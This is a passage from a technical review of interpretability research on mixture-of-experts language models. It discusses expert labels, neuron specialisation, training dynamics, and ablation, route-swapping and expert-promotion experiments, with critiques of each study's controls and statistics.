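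Herbst and colleagues also tested the labels on new sentences. For 30 experts in OLMoE, a language model used each label to write sentences with a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most of the sentences, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. In sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

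The test supports the labels less strongly than these results suggest. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking among the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. If the router used all 64 experts equally, it would leave each one out 87.5% of the time. The labels do help predict the routing, since the router selected the experts much more often in their own sentences. The cases where an expert contributed more than any other are better evidence of what it does.

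### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both research teams reject the idea that experts correspond to broad subjects such as biology, but they disagree about whether an expert has one narrow task or several. An expert with clean neurons could still have several tasks, with one neuron for bruises and another for diodes. Herbst and colleagues infer a single task from clean neurons by assuming that the router sends each expert a related family of tokens. Lasy and colleagues dispute that assumption.

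*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses small artificial models to show how an expert can represent several features cleanly. Experts that represented more features this way were usually active less often overall, but much more often when those features were present. Lasy and colleagues point out that such an expert can represent each feature cleanly even if the router sends it unrelated features.

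Herbst and colleagues also studied the words that experts promote. They divided the vocabulary by meaning into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's promoted words differed from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 groups, which they take as further evidence that the experts perform narrow tasks.

However, an expert with two unrelated tasks could produce the same pattern. In this hypothetical case, an expert promotes only diseases and programming commands:

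| Words | Layer average | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 25% | 50% |
| Medicines | 25% | 0% |
| Programming commands | 25% | 50% |
| File names | 25% | 0% |

With two broad groups, medicine and computing, the expert matches the layer average exactly and scores 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores 0.31 with the four narrow groups. Merging groups can never increase this kind of score, so finer divisions tend to score higher regardless of what the experts compute.

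Lasy and colleagues repeated Herbst and colleagues' labelling procedure and scored the labels with their own test. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which draw on 45 features per expert.

Differences between the tests explain part of this drop. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "active" would give an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, so the same answer would give 0.26. A label that correctly classifies 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives would have an F1 of 0.80 in the balanced test and 0.55 in the unbalanced one.

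The drop from 0.55 to 0.31 would need another explanation. Lasy and colleagues may have scored lower because they required a closer match between label and passage, or because they drew positive examples from a wide range of activity, whereas Herbst and colleagues used the passages where the expert was most active. An expert that sometimes closes brackets very strongly, but mostly does other things weakly, would do well in Herbst and colleagues' test and badly in Lasy and colleagues' test. In OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero in the wider test.

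The two accounts are therefore compatible. A short label can describe what an expert does when its influence is greatest, and the expert may also do several unrelated tasks at other times. The accounts conflict if we take the label as a complete description, and in that case the wider test favours Lasy and colleagues. Herbst and colleagues also say that some mixing of concepts probably remains. Anyone who reads an attribution table needs the wider description, because the table counts every token that an expert receives.

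### Neurons inside the experts

If one expert can do unrelated work with different neurons, we can look for specialisation among the neurons directly. Zhou and colleagues measure a neuron's importance for a category as

importance = √(Σ (g·a)²) · ‖w‖

where the sum runs over the category's tokens, g is the expert's routing weight, a is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. A neuron therefore counts as important if the router often selects its expert and the neuron also contributes strongly.

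The comparison used the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different subjects shared 15–24%. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

The router could produce some of this overlap by itself, since samples from the same subject go to similar experts. To remove this effect, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random. For example, if an expert has 1,000 neurons and contributes 100 to each set, the two sets would share 10 of them on average. The real overlap exceeded this baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model, so the same neurons recur within the experts.

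They then looked at neurons that were important for only one subject. On average, 13–23% of the experts had significantly more than their share of a given subject's neurons, and together these experts held 66–83% of that subject's neurons. Routing counts showed that the router tended to select these experts more often for that subject, but they also contained neurons for other subjects.

These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. A table can show a moderate preference for certain experts in medical texts because those experts contain many medical neurons. They are not necessarily medical experts, because they also process code or mathematics.

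We can also use the method to check whether an expert applies a common rule to two categories that share it. For a hypothetical expert with 1,000 neurons, we split the legal texts randomly into two halves, draw a sample of medical texts the same size as one half, and find the 100 most important neurons for each of the three sets. If the legal halves share 70 of these neurons but legal and medical texts share only 20, the expert computes largely different things for the two subjects. If legal and medical texts also share about 70, the case for a common rule is much stronger.

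We should compare the same words in both kinds of text, because vocabulary accounts for part of the difference. We should also compare the expert's output vectors, because different neurons can produce nearly the same output.

### How specialisation changes during training

The relation between routing and computation can change as a model learns. Zhou and colleagues ranked experts and neurons by importance at successive points in the first, main phase of training. Between neighbouring points, the median rank correlation was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons in OLMoE, and 0.92 and 0.84 in OpenMoE. The neuron rankings changed much more over the whole phase, with the first and last correlating at only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

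Neurons changed in importance even between points in training where the routing was nearly the same. Two versions of a model could therefore have nearly the same attribution table while their experts work differently inside. Most of the reorganisation was complete by the end of the next training phase, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) uses the features of sparse autoencoders to measure how strongly experts specialise by meaning. Its measure, a single number called the Semantic Specialization Index, did not rise steadily during training, and better language modelling did not always come with more specialisation.

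The paper suggests there may be an optimal level of specialisation. An index that changes during training is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because many other things change at the same time. Testing the suggestion would require training models that differ only in how specialised their experts are. An investigator who has interpreted the experts in one version of a model should repeat the analysis after further training, even if the routing looks the same.

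## Changing the route to test whether the grouping matters

An expert can contain many medical neurons and still make little difference to what a model predicts about medicine, because other experts may do the same work equally well. To find out whether a grouping matters, we can change the route and measure the effect on the predictions. There are three main tests:

- Remove the experts that a category uses most. If the category depends on them, its loss should rise much more than that of other categories.
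- Swap the routes of two categories. If both need the same experts, this should do little harm.
- Promote chosen experts by raising their router scores. If a category does badly because the router seldom sends it to these experts, its results should improve.

### Telling a grouping from general damage

Each test can also cause harm unrelated to the category, because a token sent along an unusual route may get a poor output, which then disturbs the later layers.

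For removals, the remedy is to remove other experts at random and compare the damage. The random experts should receive the same share of the routing weight on the category's texts. If the supposed French experts receive 30% of the weight on French texts and the random ones receive 10%, removing the French experts will probably do more damage whatever they compute. We also have to measure the damage to other categories, since an expert that every category needs is no evidence for a grouping.

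The invented figures below show the rise in loss, in nats per token, after removals in two models. In both, the router sends French mainly to group A and code mainly to group B.

| Removed experts | Model 1: French | Model 1: code | Model 2: French | Model 2: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Equally busy random experts | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

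The results for Model 1 support the grouping, because removing each group mainly harms its own category, and harms it far more than removing random experts does. The results for Model 2 do not support it, because group A is important but matters almost as much for code as for French, and removing group B does about as much harm as removing random experts. The two models could still have identical attribution tables.

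*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), which looks for the experts behind single facts, adds another control by removing experts that the same method picked for a different question. This did only slightly more harm than removing random experts, so the method was not just finding experts that are needed for every question.

The result also depends on how we remove an expert. We can set its output to zero, or we can block its score so that the gate divides its weight among the others. In the electricity example, setting expert 1's output to zero lowers the prediction from 38.1 kW to about 11 kW, but blocking its score lowers the prediction only to about 34 kW. The first method measures how much the expert contributes, and the second measures how well the others can replace it.

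### Removing experts from language models

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a removal test on Command A+, a language model that uses eight of 128 experts per token. Before removing any experts, they fixed a group for each of six categories, made up of the 16 experts that the category favoured most. They called a group a module if removing it harmed its own category more than removing 16 random experts did, and harmed no related category more than a third as much as its own.

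| Category | Rise in its own loss | Upper limit for random removal | Largest rise in a related category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these averages, but only Arabic still passes after allowing for sampling error. The result also depends on the measure. Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and by 11 points in general reasoning. This looks much less selective than the losses in the table, but the accuracy tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

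The second test is probably too strict, because it counts general damage from removing experts as evidence against a group. Removing the Spanish experts raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, but the range for removing 16 random experts extends to 0.64, so the harm to Arabic doesn't show that the Spanish experts process Arabic. Salomone and colleagues also appear to have removed the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although the same number refers to unrelated experts in different layers. However, they matched the random experts to the Spanish ones by count and not by how heavily they were used, which makes the first test easier to pass.

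A removal that does no harm is also hard to interpret. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the seven highest-weighted of a token's eight active experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the five early and middle layers they tested, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats. In the last layer it rose by 0.431 nats, mostly because of large increases on a minority of tokens. An expert in an early layer can therefore specialise in a category without the model needing it.

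Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics predict which of a token's active experts matters most. In three models, neither an expert's selection frequency nor its average weight predicted this reliably. The expert's weight on the particular token was a significant predictor only in the last layer of OLMoE, and that result would not pass both of the significance tests they required of the other statistics.

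In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) got a clearer result for languages by removing experts. They blocked the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the router used mainly for one language, then gave the model mathematics problems in that language. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Layers with blocked experts | Swahili | Bengali | German | English |
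|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 88.8% | 92.8% |
| Early | 6.8% | 53.6% | 85.6% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 48.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Late | 20.4% | 72.4% | 90.4% | 94.4% |

Blocking the Swahili experts in the early layers lowered performance by 48 points in Swahili but by only 1.6 points on average in the other seven languages. This resembles Model 1 in the invented table. The small effects in the middle layers are less informative because few experts there belong mainly to one language, so there was less to block.

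Further training can change such groups. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), additional training on balanced Hebrew and English text made experts less specific to either language. One model lost nearly all its language-specific experts.

### Swapping routes

A swap keeps the text the same but replaces its router scores with scores recorded on another text. Many tokens then get a route that the router chose for a different token, so the model's predictions will almost certainly get worse, even when both texts belong to the same category. We therefore need a swap within the same category as a baseline. Suppose the loss on a French text rises by 0.30 with the route of another French text, 0.33 with that of a Spanish text, and 0.90 with that of a computer program. The change of category then accounts for only 0.03 of the increase for Spanish but 0.60 for the program.

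Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, applied this idea to nine models that had to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct, with correct and wrong steps as the two categories. In the eight models they checked, a simple classifier could use the router scores to tell the categories apart. Given one step of each kind, it rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong 80–88% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier that used only the words of the step.

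The margin M measures each judgement, and is positive if the model leans towards "incorrect" and negative if it leans towards "correct". Suppose M is −2 for a correct step and +2 for a wrong one, and both become 0 when the two steps exchange routes. Each margin has moved towards the other step's label. This could happen because the routes carry information about correctness, or because any unfamiliar route makes the model unsure.

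To separate these explanations, Du and colleagues gave the same text two different routes from another problem:

D = M(text with the route of a wrong step) − M(text with the route of a correct step)

General damage cancels out of D, which is 0 in the example. D is positive only if the route of a wrong step pushes the judgement further towards "incorrect".

Exchanging routes in every layer shifted the margins in all nine models more than random changes of the same size did, but D was reliably positive only in gpt-oss-20b. In six models, even the upper end of D's confidence interval was less than 15% of the shift from exchanging routes. The test could detect an effect, since replacing the experts' combined output in a single layer gave a reliably positive D in five models.

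The routers thus respond differently to correct and wrong steps, but this has little effect on the judgement. A claim about routing can be true even when the difference hardly affects the output we care about.

### Promoting the experts that English uses

The strongest evidence that a grouping can matter comes from a study of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues, in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran translations of the same passages through four models. They averaged the routing weights over each passage and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used earlier) between each translation and the English version, correcting for how concentrated the weights were. For most languages the models handled well, the routing was closest to English in the middle layers and diverged in the first and last ones.

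The models also tended to understand a language better when its routing in the middle layers was closer to that of English. In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence from English and accuracy in reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was only −0.40 to −0.60. With 12 languages, a correlation of −0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.83 to 0.10. The amount of training text could also explain the pattern, because more text in a language might improve both its routing and the model's comprehension.

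The next experiment therefore changed the routing directly, in four steps:

1. Count how often the router selects each expert on English mathematics problems and on ordinary English text.
2. Keep the middle-layer experts whose selection rate is higher on mathematics by more than a chosen threshold, such as 30 percentage points.
3. Raise their scores when the model solves problems in other languages, either by half a standard deviation of the token's scores or to the highest score of any expert.
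4. Repeat the procedure with medical questions.

The table gives accuracy before and after the promotion.

| Model and task | Layers changed | Experts promoted | Other languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 95.2% → 94.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, mathematics | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 88.0% → 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 89.6% → 89.2% |
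| Qwen3-30B-A3B, medicine | 8–35 of 48 | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% | 82.4% → 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, medicine | 8–17 of 32 | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% | 75.5% → 75.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | 4–19 of 24 | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% | 79.0% → 78.1% |

The gains are small but consistent, and they come from promoting very few experts. In Qwen3, for example, these are 22 of the 3,584 experts in the layers concerned. General damage to the model cannot explain an improvement, and random changes to the router usually made results worse, as did promoting experts slightly outside the chosen layers. Mathematics results fell slightly in English, which already used these experts, so the promotion did not simply improve mathematics in every language. The results support the claim that the router sometimes fails to send inputs in other languages to useful experts that it uses for English.

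In mathematics, promotion closed 5% of the gap to English in Phi-3.5-MoE, 8% in Qwen3 and 13% in gpt-oss-20b, so these results do not show that routing causes most of the gap between languages. The effect also varied widely by language, from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili in gpt-oss-20b to a loss of 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3.

Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the threshold and the strength of the promotion separately for each model. Picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate a gain unless the final test uses new questions. Promoting other experts in the same layers, ones used just as often but not specific to mathematics, would show how much the choice of experts matters. A promoted expert may also help in Swahili without processing Swahili and English in the same way, so the experiment is only weak evidence for a rule claim.

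Blocking experts never improved results in this study. Blocking many multilingual experts in the middle layers or many task experts in the early and late layers did little harm, but blocking multilingual experts in the early and late layers or task experts in the middle layers did serious harm. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found when they removed experts. In a separate intervention, they improved results by steering middle layers towards experts that dominant languages use.

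### Domain experts and driver experts

Promoting experts has also raised scores in individual subjects. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) report that they found evidence of domain experts in ten models and got better results by steering four of those models without retraining.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, compared two ways of choosing the experts to promote. One was to choose domain experts, which the router selects often and with high certainty in a domain. The other was to choose driver experts, whose router scores have a large effect on the model's predictions. They identified driver experts by disturbing the scores slightly and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed.

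In Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, they then multiplied the chosen experts' scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across the three models, in percentage points.

| Change | Mathematics | Recognising emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts raised | +0.5 to +2.1 | +1.2 to +3.2 |
| Domain experts lowered | −0.8 to −3.3 | −5.5 to −7.3 |
| Driver experts raised | +0.5 to +2.1 | +3.0 to +5.5 |
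| Driver experts lowered | −4.9 to −8.8 | −8.3 to −11.0 |

Lowering the driver experts did more harm than lowering the domain experts in every case shown. This fits Engmann and colleagues' finding that routing statistics are a poor guide to importance. But the method partly guarantees this result, because driver experts are defined as those whose scores affect the output.

The comparison also has no control with randomly chosen experts, so we can't tell how much harm any change to the router would cause. Multiplying an expert's score is an unreliable way to promote it, because multiplication lowers a negative score, for example from −2 to −2.4, and makes the expert less likely to run. In mathematics, the results for raising domain experts and raising driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models, so they may not be separate measurements.

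### How much depends on a single expert

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a layer's output comes from the expert with the highest weight. DeepSeekMoE normally uses six routed experts per token, and running only the top one raised perplexity by about 5%. The hidden states after the layer were also very similar with one expert and with six, with cosine similarity up to 0.95.

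The similarity is less impressive than it looks, because both hidden states include the same vector u from before the experts. Let a be the output of the top expert and b the output of all six. Suppose a and b have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to u, which has length 4.4. Then

cos(u + a, u + b) = 4.4² / (4.4² + 1) = 0.95

The two expert outputs have nothing in common here, yet the result matches the highest published value. Comparing a with b directly would avoid this problem.

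The small rise in perplexity is better evidence that one expert is often enough. It doesn't show that the top expert is special, because keeping only the lowest-weighted active expert also did little harm in the early layers of OLMoE.

Individual experts can have specific effects in small models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) reuse the models from their work on routing designs, which have 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to that state. The expert's label comes from the words this vector makes more likely. For example, an expert that promotes "before", "after" and "earlier" is labeled "time".

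They tested the labels by changing one expert at a time:

- Blocking an expert for time lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking one for places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect.
- Rewriting the output vector of the expert for places lowered the probability of place words by 46%, and changed nothing on unrelated prompts.
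- Steering tokens towards the expert for time raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts. The median increase was 321%.

Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. With 12 of 1,024 experts active, a random expert would run on only about 1% of tokens, so blocking it would usually change nothing. The two labelled experts that had no effect when blocked were also rarely active on the test prompts. The rewriting experiment is more convincing because its effect was limited to the relevant prompts.

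These results are compatible with the earlier finding that different routing designs reach nearly the same loss. Ternovtsii and Bilak caution that the results may not hold for large models, whose experts can do many things at once.

Promoting two experts at once can weaken the effect. In one test, steering towards only the expert for time raised the probability of time words by 567%. Steering towards an expert for places in the same layer as well reduced that increase to 41%. Two experts in different layers interfered with each other much less.

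### Whether the router chose a good route

All these tests start from the route that the router normally takes. That route need not be the best one available, because top-k training never compares it with the alternatives. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, show this from the derivative of the loss C on one token with respect to the score of expert j:

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ·∇C·(fⱼ(x) − y) if expert j ran, and 0 if it did not

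Here y is the combined output of the experts that ran, and ∇C is the derivative of the loss with respect to y. An expert outside the top k gets no signal from this loss, even if its output would have been useful.

In the electricity example with k = 2, the gate selects experts 1 and 2, and the model predicts 31.9 kW for an office that used 42 kW. Experts 1 and 3 would have given 47.2 kW, about half as far from the true value. Training raises expert 1's score and lowers expert 2's, but it doesn't raise expert 3's. Load balancing may lead the gate to try expert 3 more often, but it doesn't depend on whether expert 3 would improve this prediction.

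To see how often this happens in language models, Yoon and colleagues took the models' own correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In the last layer, they compared each token's normal route with 32 others that used the same number of experts. They chose these alternatives by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts. They counted a route as better if it gave a higher probability to the next token of the correct solution.

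They sorted the tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Normal route ranks first | Probability with normal route | Probability with best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

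For most tokens, the choice of route hardly matters. On the hardest tokens, the best route raised the probability by 20 percentage points, and by 12 to 25 points in three other models. In the first and middle layers of Qwen3, the increase was 11 and 13 points, respectively.

These gaps overstate what a better router could achieve, because the best route was picked from 33 attempts using the right answer. The normal route ranked first on only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with 3% expected by chance, but it was among the top ten on 37%, compared with 30% by chance. This pattern suggests that the normal route is usually near the middle, with noisy variants of it scoring both higher and lower. The router isn't choosing especially bad routes for hard tokens, but it shows little ability to pick out the good ones.

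Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, which contains less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. For each difficult token, they sampled alternative routes. If one did better than the current route, training raised the scores of the experts used only in the better route and lowered the scores of those used only in the current one.

On two sets of competition problems, the retrained versions of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b were slightly more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts. Yoon and colleagues present this as evidence that a router can select better routes, not as a practical method.

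The routing itself improved less clearly. On solutions written with the old router, the new router's route ranked first on 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the correct next token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary loss would show how much of the gain in solved problems comes from comparing routes.

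The routing a model learns can therefore be poor. If legal and medical texts share experts, other experts in the same model might have handled one of them better, but training with top-k routing provides little feedback on experts that weren't selected. The shared route does show how the model processes the two kinds of text, but it is weak evidence that they belong together.

The experiment also suggests building a second attribution table from only the tokens whose predictions change substantially under alternative routes. An ordinary table counts every token equally, even though for nearly four-fifths of the tokens in this test, many other routes would have produced almost the same prediction. If French and Spanish share experts in the ordinary table but not in the second, their similarity comes mainly from tokens for which the choice of experts made little difference.
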